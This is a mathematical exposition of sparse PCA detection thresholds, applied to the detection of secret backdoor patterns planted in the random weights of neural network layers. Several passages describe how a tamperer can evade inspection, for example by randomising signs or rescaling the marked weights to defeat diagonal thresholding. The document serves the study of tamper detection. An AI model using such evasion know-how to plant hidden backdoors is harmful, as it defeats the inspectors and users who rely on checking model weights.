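# The computational hardness of detecting planted sparse signals, and what it implies for tampered model weights

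## A sparse direction hidden in random weight vectors

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises data by finding the directions in which they vary most. A direction here is a weighted combination of the measurements recorded for each item. In sparse PCA, the direction of interest combines only a few measurements, such as the activity of fifty genes out of twenty thousand. Statisticians usually study sparse PCA through the spiked covariance model, in which the data are Gaussian noise with extra variance along a hidden direction, the spike. The name comes from Johnstone's *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis* (2001), where a "spiked" covariance has variance above 1 in a few directions and exactly 1 in all the others.

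Computer scientists took an interest in sparse PCA because it seems to be solvable in principle, given enough data, but not by any fast algorithm. Brennan and Bresler (2019) treat it as the archetype of such problems in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used this presumed hardness to argue that a dishonest supplier could tamper with the random weights of a small neural network in a way that no fast test can detect.

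### The two distributions

The data are n vectors x₁, …, xₙ, each with d coordinates. Two explanations compete for them:

- **Reference distribution (the null):** every xᵢ comes independently from N(0, I).
- **Planted distribution:** every xᵢ comes independently from N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

N(0, Σ) is the multivariate normal distribution with mean zero and d × d covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the entry in row i and column j holds the covariance of coordinates i and j, which measures how much they vary together. Under the reference distribution, Σ is the identity matrix I, so the coordinates are independent and each has variance 1. Under the planted distribution, Σ is I + θvvᵀ, where v is the spike. The spike is k-sparse, meaning that exactly k of its coordinates are nonzero. Each of these equals 1/√k or −1/√k, so v has length 1.

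The effect of the extra term is easiest to see one direction at a time. For any unit vector u, the variance of the planted data along u is

uᵀ(I + θvvᵀ)u = 1 + θ(u·v)².

This equals 1 + θ along the spike and, as in the reference data, 1 in every direction perpendicular to it.

Amini and Wainwright (2009), in *High-dimensional analysis of semidefinite relaxations for sparse principal components*, write the planted data as a recipe, which makes the mechanism plainer. Draw a vector zᵢ of pure noise from N(0, I), draw one more standard normal number gᵢ, and set

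xᵢ = zᵢ + √θ · gᵢ · v.

Each data vector gets a push along v, of random size and sign. The pushes average out to zero, so the mean of every coordinate stays at zero and averaging the vectors reveals nothing about v. All the pushes lie along the same line, which shows up only in squares and products of coordinates.

The difficulty of detection depends on four numbers. The dimension d is the number of coordinates the spike could occupy, and the sample size n determines how much evidence there is. The sparsity k is the number of coordinates the spike does occupy. The signal strength θ is the total extra variance, which doesn't depend on k, so each of the k coordinates gets a share of θ/k.

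The person running the test knows all four numbers but not v, which is drawn at random once, by nature or an adversary, and used for all n vectors. If v were fixed in advance, some algorithm would have the right answer written into its code, as Wein (2025) notes about hidden structures in general in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*. Papers differ on how they draw v. Wein gives the nonzero entries random signs, while Brennan and Bresler make them all positive in their canonical version. Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2019), in *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA*, decide separately for each coordinate whether it is nonzero, so v has only roughly k nonzero entries. These choices sometimes matter in proofs but don't change the basic picture.

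### A case small enough to write out

Take d = 6, k = 2 and θ = 1, and suppose the spike falls on the second and fifth coordinates with opposite signs:

v = (0, 1/√2, 0, 0, −1/√2, 0).

The matrix vvᵀ has the entry 1/2 in the two diagonal places (2,2) and (5,5), the entry −1/2 in the places (2,5) and (5,2), and zeros elsewhere. The planted covariance matrix I + θvvᵀ is therefore

```
1     0     0     0     0     0
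0    1.5    0     0   −0.5    0
0     0     1     0     0     0
0     0     0     1     0     0
0   −0.5    0     0    1.5    0
0     0     0     0     0     1
```

Each marked coordinate has variance 1 + θ/k = 1.5, and the other four keep variance 1. The two marked coordinates have a correlation of −0.5/1.5 = −1/3. The variance along v is 1 + θ = 2, but it is only 1 along (0, 1/√2, 0, 0, 1/√2, 0), which uses the same two coordinates with matching signs. So the spike slightly increases the variances of the marked coordinates and makes them slightly correlated with each other.

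With a few hundred vectors, anyone could find this spike by looking. If θ is still 1 but d = 10,000 and k = 100, each marked coordinate has variance 1.01, and each pair of marked coordinates has covariance 0.01 or −0.01. The true covariance matrix is also unknown. Observers see only n random draws, and when n is not much larger than d, chance alone produces directions that look special. In an example from Johnstone, ten vectors of ten coordinates each were pure noise with a true variance of 1 in every direction, yet the variances along the sample's principal directions ranged from 0.003 to 3.07. A planted spike with θ = 1 has a variance of 2, so in a sample that small, noise can easily produce a direction with higher variance than the spike.

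### A layer of weights as data

A layer of a neural network takes in d numbers. Each neuron multiplies those numbers by its own d weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The layer's weights form a matrix in which each row is the d-dimensional weight vector of one neuron. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) describes random feature networks, in which these rows are independent draws from a single distribution and training adjusts only the weights that come after them. If that distribution is N(0, I), the weight matrix is exactly a sample from the reference distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues use a first layer of this kind with ReLU neurons, which replace negative sums with zero.

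| Symbol | In the statistical problem | In the weight matrix |
|---|---|---|
| d | coordinates of each vector | inputs to the layer |
| n | number of vectors | neurons in the layer |
| v | the spike | a hidden pattern over the inputs |
| k | nonzero coordinates of the spike | inputs that the pattern involves |
| θ | extra variance along the spike | how strongly the tampering marks the weights |

Tampering follows the recipe above. Whoever draws the weights picks a secret v and adds √θ · gᵢ · v to the honest random weights of neuron i. In the small example, the layer has six inputs, and each neuron's weights on inputs 2 and 5 change by equal and opposite amounts, which vary randomly from neuron to neuron. Shifting the input by one unit along v then changes the neurons' sums by amounts with variance 1 + θ, compared with 1 in an honest layer, so anyone who knows v knows a direction in which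 the layer is unusually sensitive.

Real networks often start from normal weights with a variance other than 1. This makes no important difference, because dividing every weight by the known standard deviation restores the variance of 1 that the model assumes. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of the weight matrices of trained networks, describes normally distributed entries as typical at initialisation.

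This interpretation is exact only for layers with randomly drawn weights. Training produces directions of unusual variance by itself, so a trained layer is not a sample from N(0, I) even if no one has tampered with it. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) derives how these directions can emerge from the noise as weight updates accumulate, and *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that some of them carry no information about the task.

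### Detection and recovery

Detection means deciding which of the two distributions the data came from, while recovery means estimating the spike from planted data. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Optimal Detection of Sparse Principal Components in High Dimension*, ask how much variance a sparse direction must account for before a statistical procedure can detect it. Someone inspecting a purchased network might be content with detection, since a positive result is reason enough to reject the network. Recovery would also show them which inputs the hidden pattern involves.

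Ding and colleagues call recovery weak if the squared inner product between the estimate and v stays away from zero, strong if it tends to 1, and exact if the estimate equals v with probability tending to 1. All three definitions are up to sign, because v and −v give the same matrix vvᵀ and hence the same data.

Recovery is usually at least as hard as detection, because an algorithm for recovery can be turned into a test. The test runs the algorithm on the data, measures the variance along the direction it returns, and answers "planted" if the variance is close to 1 + θ. This argument requires that reference data contain no equally good sparse direction by chance, and Wein notes that it becomes less clear when recovery is only approximate. A test for detection can't always be turned into an algorithm for recovery. Wein's example is a graph with an unusually dense patch, where counting all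 the edges can reveal that the patch exists but not where it is. For spiked models, however, Ding and colleagues report that a given amount of computing time typically allows strong detection and weak recovery at the same parameter settings.

### How good a test has to be

A test is any procedure that takes the n vectors and returns either "planted" or "reference". It can go wrong by returning "planted" on reference data (a false alarm) or "reference" on planted data (a miss). Its distinguishing advantage puts both errors into one number:

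advantage = | P(returns "planted" on planted data) − P(returns "planted" on reference data) |.

Random guessing has advantage 0, and a perfect test has advantage 1. For any test that does no worse than guessing, the two error rates add up to 1 minus the advantage.

Most theorems about such tests are asymptotic. They describe the limit of a sequence of problems in which d grows and the other quantities follow some rule, say n = 2d and k = √d with θ constant. Older work in statistics usually fixed d and let n grow. Amini and Wainwright point out that the sampling noise then dies away and ordinary PCA finds the right directions. When d and n grow together, the noise remains, which makes the problem difficult. Asymptotic theorems give no guarantee for a particular layer with, say, 4,096 inputs. Berthet and Rigollet, however, prove bounds that hold at finite sizes.

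A test achieves strong detection if both error rates tend to zero, so that its advantage tends to 1. It achieves weak detection if its advantage stays above some positive constant. *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013) uses a practical standard between the two, in which neither error rate may exceed a fixed tolerance such as 5%.

The difference between strong and weak is large, and Wein has a simple test that shows it. Square every entry of the data, add up all nd squares and compare the total with a cutoff. On reference data the total has mean nd and standard deviation √(2nd). A spike raises the mean by nθ, which comes to θ√(n/(2d)) standard deviations. With n = d and θ = 1 that is about 0.71 standard deviations, no matter how large d gets. The best cutoff then flags about 64% of planted samples and 36% of reference samples, for an advantage of roughly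 0.28. Nobody would convict a supplier on that evidence. Still, it beats guessing, it takes almost no computing time, and it works without any idea of where the spike is. (If the layer has far fewer neurons than inputs, the shift shrinks towards nothing.)

Cryptographers want to rule out even this. Their definition of "looks the same" depends on polynomial time, the usual formal stand-in for "fast". An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input size. It may also use random numbers. Computing the covariance matrix of the sample takes about nd² multiplications, so doubling both n and d makes the work eight times as long, which is tolerable. Trying every possible set of k marked coordinates quickly becomes infeasible, since there are 15 sets when d = 6 and k = 2, and about 6.5 × 10²⁴¹ when d = 10,000 and k = 100. Polynomial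 time is a bit crude as a definition of "fast", since a running time of d⁵⁰ qualifies and is useless in practice, but it separates these two cases correctly.

Goldwasser and colleagues call two distributions computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below 1 divided by any fixed power of the problem size. An advantage of 0.28 is far from negligible. A buyer who receives many independently drawn networks from the same supplier can also turn a small advantage into a reliable verdict on the supplier by running a weak test on each network and pooling the results. With an advantage of a, this takes on the order of 1/a² networks. A proof that no fast algorithm achieves strong detection is therefore much weaker than a proof of indistinguishability.

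The statistical threshold is the signal strength below which no test works, however long it runs. The computational threshold is the signal strength below which no known polynomial-time test works. When the computational threshold is higher, the problem has a statistical-computational gap, and the signal strengths between the two thresholds are its hard region.

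## When the hidden direction can be detected at all

The minimum strength at which a spike can be detected depends on what the tester knows. The derivation is easiest if we first assume that the tester knows v exactly, as the person who planted it does, and then drop that assumption.

### A known direction

For a unit vector u, the sample variance along u is

V̂(u) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (u·xᵢ)².

On reference data, each u·xᵢ is standard normal. Its square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the average of n such squares has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/n), which is about 0.014 for n = 10,000. On planted data, V̂(v) has mean 1 + θ. The obvious test is to compute V̂(v) and classify the data as planted if the result is above a cutoff between 1 and 1 + θ.

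With θ = 0.014, the two means are one standard deviation apart, and the best cutoff gives an advantage of about 0.38. Reducing both error rates to 5% requires θ of about 0.05. Neither d nor k appears in this calculation, so the test is as accurate for a layer with a million inputs as for one with fifty. It also takes little computation. Only k coordinates of v are nonzero, so the test needs about nk multiplications, or a million when k = 100.

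No other test does better when v is known. The reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, on which Banks and Moore (2016), in *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization*, also rely. Among all tests with a given false alarm rate, the one with the fewest misses puts a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the data under the planted distribution divided by their density under the reference distribution. Extending a calculation by Berthet and Rigollet from one vector to n gives

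L_v = (1 + θ)^(−n/2) · exp( nθ · V̂(v) / (2(1 + θ)) ).

The data enter this formula only through V̂(v), and L_v rises with V̂(v). A cutoff on one is therefore a cutoff on the other.

### Searching every support

A tester who doesn't know v can compute the sample variance along every possible spike and keep the largest value. The nonzero entries are ±1/√k, so there are finitely many candidates. There are C(d,k) ways to choose the support (the set of k marked coordinates) and 2^(k−1) sign patterns for each, counting v and −v once, which gives M = C(d,k)·2^(k−1) candidates in total.

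On planted data the largest value is at least V̂(v), which is close to 1 + θ. The trouble comes from the reference data, where each candidate has a tiny chance of looking impressive and there are a great many candidates. For a single direction u and any λ > 1, the standard tail bound is

P( V̂(u) ≥ λ ) ≤ exp( −(n/2)(λ − 1 − log λ) ).

If λ = 1 + ε with ε small, the right-hand side is roughly exp(−nε²/4). The probability that at least one of M events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any candidate reaches 1 + ε is at most about M · exp(−nε²/4). This becomes small once ε is a little above 2√(log M / n). Since C(d,k) is at most (ed/k)^k, log M is at most k log(2ed/k). Pure noise therefore produces a largest sparse variance of at most about

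1 + 2√( k log(2ed/k) / n ).

The search succeeds when 1 + θ is clearly above this, which requires θ of order √(k log(d/k)/n). Berthet and Rigollet prove the same for spikes whose nonzero entries can take any values. They replace the infinitely many directions on each support with a grid of at most 9^k points. This increases the number inside the logarithm and raises the constant in front from 2 to 4, but the order of θ stays the same.

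The union bound could be too pessimistic, because it ignores the heavy overlap between candidates. Two spikes that share 99 of their 100 coordinates have nearly the same sample variance, so they hardly count as two separate chances for noise to mislead. It turns out that almost nothing is lost. Cai, Jiang and Li (2019), in *Asymptotic Analysis for Extreme Eigenvalues of Principal Minors of Random Matrices*, proved that the largest k-sparse variance of reference data really is about 1 + 2√(k log d / n), provided that k is fixed or grows very slowly. For fixed k and n proportional to log d, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme principal minors of Wishart and deformed GOE matrices*, found the exact limit. It is the solution λ > 1 of

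λ − log λ − 1 = 2k log d / n,

which is precisely where the union bound stops working, since M grows like d^k when k is fixed. The equation also explains why the square-root rule needs its result to be below 1. When k log d is much larger than n, λ grows in proportion to k log d / n instead of its square root, and the spike must keep pace.

### Why no cleverer test succeeds

Below this level the search fails, but some quite different test might still work. To rule that out, statisticians go back to the likelihood ratio. The tester doesn't know v, so the relevant ratio L is the average of L_v over all M candidates. On reference data its mean is 1. Its second moment, E[L²], limits every test at once. If A is the event that a test returns "planted", the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

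P(A on planted data) ≤ √( E[L²] · P(A on reference data) ).

If E[L²] stays bounded as d grows, then for any test whose false alarm rate goes to zero, the detection rate on planted data also goes to zero, so strong detection is impossible. No test has an advantage above ½√(E[L²] − 1), so when E[L²] tends to 1, even weak detection is impossible.

For this problem the second moment has a compact form:

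E[L²] = E[ (1 − θ²(v·v′)²)^(−n/2) ],

where v and v′ are two spikes drawn independently. Everything depends on how much two random spikes overlap. Usually they barely do. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, two random supports share one coordinate on average, so v·v′ is typically around 0.01 and the term in brackets contributes almost exactly 1. The danger lies in rare pairs with a large overlap, for which the term is enormous. In the extreme case v′ equals v or −v, which has probability 1/M and adds about exp(nθ²/2 − log M) to the average. That is negligible as long as θ is below √(2 log M / n), which is again of order √(k log(d/k)/n). The number of candidates thus sets both the level that noise reaches in the search and the level below which every test fails.

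For the harder case of pairs with an intermediate overlap, Cai, Ma and Wu (2013), in *Optimal Estimation and Rank Detection for Sparse Spiked Covariance Matrices*, treat the overlap as a random walk with a random number of steps. Each shared coordinate adds +1 if the signs agree and −1 if they don't. They prove for every k that if θ is at most 1 and at most √(βk log(ed/k)/n), for a constant β below 1/36, then the two error rates of any test add up to at least a positive number that depends only on β and approaches 1 as β shrinks.

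An earlier bound by Berthet and Rigollet has log(1 + Cd/k²), with C a constant, where this one has log(ed/k). The two agree when k is well below √d, but for k = 300 and d = 10,000 the earlier one is much weaker. Part of the difference arises because Berthet and Rigollet used spikes with only positive entries, which are easier to detect when k is above roughly d^(2/3). The tester can measure the variance along (1, …, 1)/√d, a direction known in advance, where a positive spike adds θk/d. With d = n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, this works at θ of order 0.1, while a spike with random signs needs about 0.5. A tamperer using a pattern that wide could therefore make it harder to detect by randomising the signs.

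Recovery becomes possible at about the same signal strength as detection. Wang, Berthet and Samworth (2016), in *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components*, measured error as the sine of the angle between the estimate and the true spike. They showed that, for k up to √d, the best achievable error is of order √(k log d/(nθ²)), which becomes small once θ is well above the detection level.

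### The numbers for d = n = 10,000

The derivation shows how the threshold depends on k, d and n, but it doesn't determine the constant in front. The third column below sets this constant to 1, and the fourth sets it to 2, the value that the search calculation suggests. Banks and Moore proved that 2 is exactly right for a closely related model, a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise plus a spike, in the limit of small k/d. The last column gives the strength at which the union bound above, with its full exponent, guarantees that both of the search's error rates are below 5%.

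| k | Supports to search | θ, constant 1 | θ, constant 2 | θ at which the search provably works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 × 10⁶¹ | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 6.5 × 10²⁴¹ | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 3.5 × 10⁵⁸³ | 0.32 | 0.65 | 1.08 |

For comparison, the known-direction figure on the constant-1 scale is 0.014, whatever the value of k.

The second-moment formula gives a lower bound on the threshold at the same sizes. For k = 100 and θ = 0.2, it comes to about 1.02, so no test has an advantage above roughly 0.07. At θ = 0.3, that limit on the advantage is about 0.11. The true threshold for k = 100 must therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.65. The constant 1 is a bit optimistic for the searcher, and is only reliable for the order of magnitude.

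### What the search would cost

The search is a mathematical device that nobody could run in practice. Even for the easiest row of the table, k = 20, a machine that checked 10¹⁸ supports per second would need about 4 × 10⁴³ seconds, or roughly 10²⁶ times the age of the universe. At k = 100 it would need far longer still. Ding and colleagues put the running time at roughly exp(k), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so faster hardware raises the largest searchable k by only a few coordinates.

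For arbitrary matrices, there is probably no shortcut that finds the best support without trying them all. Berthet and Rigollet point out that this problem includes the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to each other. If the matrix A represents the graph, with ones on the diagonal and for joined pairs, and zeros elsewhere, then its largest k-sparse eigenvalue (the largest value of uᵀAu over k-sparse unit vectors u) equals k exactly when such a group exists. The clique problem is NP-complete, so a fast method that worked for every matrix would give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none has been found in decades.

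That argument is limited, though, because a sample covariance matrix is random, and Berthet and Rigollet themselves stress that worst-case hardness doesn't carry over to it. A test needs to succeed only on most random draws, and it doesn't have to compute the largest sparse variance. So even if this particular search is infeasible, polynomial-time tests or searches with intermediate running times might still reach the statistical threshold.

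### The planter and the searcher

Whoever planted the spike knows its direction, so they have only one direction to check and need θ of order √(2/n) to detect it. Someone searching for the spike in the same data has M directions to check, and needs θ to be larger by a factor of about √(k log(d/k)/2), which is 15 when k = 100 and d = 10,000. The searcher can make up the difference with more data, but the number of vectors has to increase by the square of that factor. If the planter can just detect a spike in 10,000 vectors, the searcher would need about 2.3 million.

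With k = 100, θ = 0.1 and d = n = 10,000, the planter's test has an advantage above 0.999. For everyone else, E[L²] is about 1.005, so no test has an advantage above 0.04, even with unlimited computing time. The crude test from the previous section, which adds up all the squared entries, already achieves about 0.03. The planter of a mark this faint in a weight matrix of this size could therefore detect it almost every time, while an inspector who sees only the weights could do little better than guess. This result doesn't depend on any assumption about computational hardness.

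The planter's only advantage is knowing v, which takes about 900 bits to write down when k = 100. An inspector who had v could run the planter's test in a fraction of a second. Partial knowledge also helps. An inspector who knew which 100 inputs the pattern involves, but not their signs, would need θ of order √(k/n), or about 0.1, to detect the pattern, because only the sign patterns would be left to search.

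Computational hardness starts to matter once the spike is stronger than the searcher's statistical threshold. The weights then contain evidence of tampering that an inspector with unlimited time would find.

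## What fast algorithms can detect

An inspector with limited time has several tests to choose from, and nearly all of them start from the sample covariance matrix

Σ̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

This is the sample's version of Σ, and uᵀΣ̂u is the sample variance V̂(u) along a direction u.

### The largest eigenvalue

The simplest way to avoid searching through supports is to drop the sparsity requirement and maximize V̂(u) over all unit vectors u. The maximum is the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂, which standard software can easily compute for d = 10,000. The test outputs "planted" if this eigenvalue is unusually large.

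On reference data, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance Σ̂ is already far above 1. When d and n grow together with ratio γ = d/n, the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂ fill the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², known as the bulk. With d = n, the bulk runs from 0 to 4.

When d = n, the test needs only θ above 1, even though the spike's variance, 1 + θ, doesn't exceed the largest eigenvalue of pure noise until θ is above 3. The lower threshold is possible because the top eigenvector can tilt from v towards noise directions that happen to line up with the random pushes gᵢ, and so pick up variance from both.

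To see where the transition falls, split each data vector into its component along v, which has variance 1 + θ, and the rest, which is pure noise. Let μ₁, …, μₙ be the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix of inner products between the noise parts, divided by n, and let G(λ) be the average of 1/(λ − μᵢ). Adding the component along v produces a new eigenvalue at a point λ outside the bulk when

(1 + θ) · G(λ) = 1.

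For pure noise, random matrix theory gives λ = 1/G + γ/(1 − G). As λ moves right from the edge of the bulk, G falls from 1/(1 + √γ) towards zero. The equation therefore has a solution only if 1/(1 + θ) is less than 1/(1 + √γ), which means

θ > √(d/n).

Substituting G = 1/(1 + θ) then puts the new eigenvalue at (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ). If θ is at or below √(d/n), the largest eigenvalue converges to the edge of the bulk, just as it does on reference data. This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* proved it for complex-valued data, and others later proved it for real data.

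With d = n, a spike of strength 1.5 puts the top eigenvalue at about 4.17, compared with about 4 for reference data. The difference is easy to detect when n = 10,000, since Johnstone's formula gives the reference eigenvalue a standard deviation of only about 0.007. The top eigenvector also becomes informative about v at the transition. Its squared inner product with v tends to zero below the transition and to (1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + γ/θ) above it, which is 1/3 in this example and 1/2 at θ = 2.

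No test does better than the eigenvalue test on dense spikes. Ding and colleagues report that strong detection below √(d/n) is impossible, even with unlimited computing time, if the spike is equally likely to point in any direction or has entries ±1/√d in every coordinate. But the eigenvalue test doesn't benefit from sparsity, because rotating the data leaves the eigenvalues of Σ̂ unchanged, and a rotation can turn a sparse spike into a dense one. To detect a sparse spike below √(d/n), a test has to use the coordinates themselves.

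Above the transition, sparsity makes recovery easy. Krauthgamer, Nadler and Vilenchik (2013) proved in *Do semidefinite relaxations solve sparse PCA up to the information limit?* that for d larger than n and a fixed θ above √(d/n), the k largest entries of the top eigenvector identify the signal's coordinates exactly if k is small compared with n/log d.

### One coordinate at a time

Diagonal thresholding, which Johnstone and Lu introduced, uses only the diagonal of Σ̂. A marked coordinate has variance 1 + θ/k, so the test computes the d sample variances and outputs "planted" if the largest is above a cutoff. To recover the signal, the algorithm keeps the k coordinates with the largest variances and runs PCA on them. The test takes about nd multiplications, or 10⁸ when d = n = 10,000.

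On reference data, each sample variance has a standard deviation of √(2/n), and the largest of the d variances is about 1 + 2√(log d/n). The excess θ/k must be at least comparable to 2√(log d/n) to be detectable, so the method needs θ of order k√(log d/n). For recovery, Amini and Wainwright proved that diagonal thresholding finds the support when θ is a large enough multiple of k√(log d/n) and fails when the multiple is too small.

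The method's weakness is that it examines the k marked coordinates separately. Even if the spike's total variance is large, each coordinate's share must stand out against the largest of d noise variances. This uses the data poorly when the spike is wide. With d = n = 10,000 and k = 300, bringing both error rates down to 5% requires a θ of about 8.8, while the crude test that adds up all the squared entries needs a θ of only about 4.7.

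A tamperer can also defeat diagonal thresholding completely by dividing every marked weight by √(1 + θ/k). Every coordinate then has variance 1, so the diagonal no longer reveals the spike, although the marked coordinates remain correlated. The result is no longer exactly the spiked model. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (Iakovidis and Pensia, 2026) makes the more general point that outside the spiked model, the diagonal need not reveal which coordinates matter.

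### Pairs of coordinates

A spike leaves k marks on the diagonal of the covariance matrix and k(k − 1) marks off it. Each marked pair has covariance θ/k or −θ/k, while sampling noise gives every off-diagonal entry a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Covariance thresholding, which Krauthgamer and colleagues proposed, makes use of all these pairs at once:

1. Compute Σ̂.
2. Set to zero every off-diagonal entry smaller in absolute value than τ/√n, for a chosen constant τ.
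3. Compute the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix, and answer "planted" if it is above a cutoff.

The top eigenvector of the same matrix serves for recovery, since its largest entries indicate the support.

Suppose d = n = 10,000, k = 10, θ = 1 and τ = 5, and leave out the diagonal. The 45 marked pairs have covariances of about 0.1 in absolute value, the noise has standard deviation 0.01, and the threshold is 0.05. About 29 of the roughly 50 million unmarked pairs exceed the threshold by chance. They are scattered over the matrix, so a typical one produces an isolated eigenvalue of about 0.05. The marked pairs all lie in one 10 × 10 block and together produce an eigenvalue of about 0.9.

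The threshold can therefore be low enough to let some noise through, as long as the surviving entries don't combine into a large eigenvalue. A τ of order √(log d) would remove practically all the noise, but it would also bring back the logarithm from diagonal thresholding. In *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding*, Deshpande and Montanari (2013) chose a lower τ and bounded the eigenvalues of the remaining noise. They used soft thresholding, which moves every entry towards zero by τ/√n and stops at zero.

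A rough calculation gives their result. Let s(τ) be the standard deviation of a standard normal variable after soft thresholding at τ. The noise that remains has a largest eigenvalue of about 2s(τ)√(d/n), while the marked block loses at most kτ/√n. As τ grows, s(τ)² shrinks roughly like exp(−τ²/2), so setting τ = √(2 log(d/k²)) brings the noise down to order k/√n. The spike stands out once θ is of order

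k√(log(d/k²)/n).

Deshpande and Montanari proved this for k below √n and θ up to 1, with the logarithm replaced by 1 wherever it is less than 1. When k is close to √d, this makes the requirement k/√n. For sparser spikes, the gain is only a constant factor. For example, at k = d^0.4, log(d/k²) is a fifth of log d.

Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, located the transition exactly for k proportional to √n and d proportional to n. They allowed any odd function of the off-diagonal entries in place of thresholding and asked which function detects the weakest spike. They computed the answer numerically, but their equations simplify. With the best function, the transition is at the θ that solves

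sinh(nθ²/k²) = d/k²,

where sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. If k is far above √d, both sides are small, sinh x is close to x, and the solution is θ = √(d/n), the threshold of the eigenvalue test. If k is far below √d, sinh x is close to eˣ/2, and the solution is (k/√n)·√(log(2d/k²)), which is Deshpande and Montanari's rate with a constant of 1. Between the two, the best function always does strictly better than the eigenvalue test, by a margin that vanishes as k grows.

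Soft thresholding with a well-chosen τ comes within 0.05 of this optimum in the paper's calculations. The paper also reports simulations with n = 10,000, d = 5,000 and k = 25. At these sizes, the eigenvalue test needs θ above 0.71, and the formula gives a best transition of 0.42. Soft thresholding scored 99.84% on average for finding the marked coordinates at θ = 0.65, and it recovered the spike exactly in every run from θ = 0.75 upwards.

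Covariance thresholding fails on wider spikes because the covariance of each marked pair, θ/k, falls below the noise level of 1/√n. No threshold can then remove much noise without also removing the signal. The best function to apply to the covariance entries becomes nearly linear for typical entries, which amounts to not thresholding.

### Relaxing the search

Semidefinite relaxation tries to keep the sparse search but make it tractable. For a k-sparse unit vector u, let Z = uuᵀ. The sample variance along u equals Tr(Σ̂Z), where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix Z has no negative eigenvalues, its trace is 1, its entries sum to at most k in absolute value, and its rank is one. The relaxation drops the rank condition and solves

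maximise Tr(Σ̂Z) over all Z with Z ⪰ 0, Tr(Z) = 1 and Σᵢⱼ|Zᵢⱼ| ≤ k,

where Z ⪰ 0 means that Z is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. This is a convex problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The fast test of Berthet and Rigollet compares the maximum with a cutoff.

Every sparse direction is still a legal choice, so on planted data the maximum is at least about 1 + θ. For reference data, a bound that holds for any symmetric matrix U shows how large the maximum can get:

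Tr(Σ̂Z) ≤ λmax(Σ̂ − U) + k · max|Uᵢⱼ|,

where λmax stands for the largest eigenvalue. With U = Σ̂ − I, the right-hand side is about 1 + 2k√(log d/n), so the relaxation needs no more than the order of θ that diagonal thresholding needs. With U = 0, it is the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂. If U is the part of Σ̂ − I that soft thresholding removes, then Σ̂ − U is the identity plus the thresholded matrix, and the calculation for covariance thresholding applies. When d and n are of similar size, the relaxation therefore matches all three earlier tests up to constant factors.

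Amini and Wainwright proved that whenever the best Z has rank one, it reveals the support at signal strengths down to the order of the statistical threshold. Krauthgamer and colleagues then showed that the best Z does not have rank one, and the method fails, for θ up to √(d/n) and k above order √n when d is a large enough multiple of n.

An example with pure noise makes the relaxation's failure plausible. Suppose Z is the sample covariance matrix divided by its trace. With d = n = 10,000, the absolute values of its entries add up to about 81, so the sparsity constraint allows this Z for any k of 81 or more. Its score is 1 + d/n = 2, the same score that a real spike with θ = 1 guarantees. In simulations by Krauthgamer and colleagues, the relaxation performed about as well as diagonal thresholding.

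Unlike thresholding, the relaxation provides a certificate, because a low maximum proves that no k-sparse direction in the data has a high sample variance, however the data came about. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (2026) constructs covariance matrices for which thresholding changes the leading direction, so the algorithm returns the wrong one. d'Orsi (2020), in *Sparse PCA*, found that the best guarantees for the spiked model no longer hold under small adversarial changes to the data, whereas algorithms built on certificates withstand them. This matters for tampered weights because whoever plants the spike can also add a few distortions aimed at a known test.

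According to Iakovidis and Pensia, existing general-purpose solvers take order d⁴ steps or more to compute the certificate. For d = 10,000, d⁴ is 10¹⁶. For very small k, their algorithm takes only order d² steps. It either certifies that no k-sparse direction has variance above 2 or returns evidence of a direction with variance at least 1, though that evidence may involve up to order k² coordinates. It needs about k² log d vectors, as the standard relaxation does, so it is faster but doesn't detect weaker spikes.

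### The computational threshold

Leaving out logarithms and constants, the weakest spike that any of these tests can detect has strength

θ ≈ min( k/√n, √(d/n) ).

The two expressions are equal at k = √d. For smaller k, the threshold is where the covariance of a marked pair, θ/k, equals the sampling noise in a single entry, 1/√n. For larger k, the eigenvalue test sets the threshold. Brennan and Bresler give k/√n as the best that polynomial-time algorithms achieve for sparse spikes, and *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026) still describes covariance thresholding as the best known polynomial-time algorithm. The evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm does better comes from reductions and from lower bounds for particular kinds of algorithm.

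The formula assumes random signs. If all the nonzero entries are positive, the fixed-direction test from the previous section does better for wide spikes. The formula also describes only strong detection. When d and n are of similar size, summing all the squared entries achieves weak detection at any constant θ.

Even for strong detection, the constant in front of k/√n can be lowered. Feldman and colleagues describe an algorithm by Novikov with an integer parameter t that runs in time n·d^O(t) and needs a θ that falls roughly as 1/√t. Polynomial-time algorithms can therefore lower the threshold by any fixed constant factor, though the running time soon becomes impractical as the factor grows.

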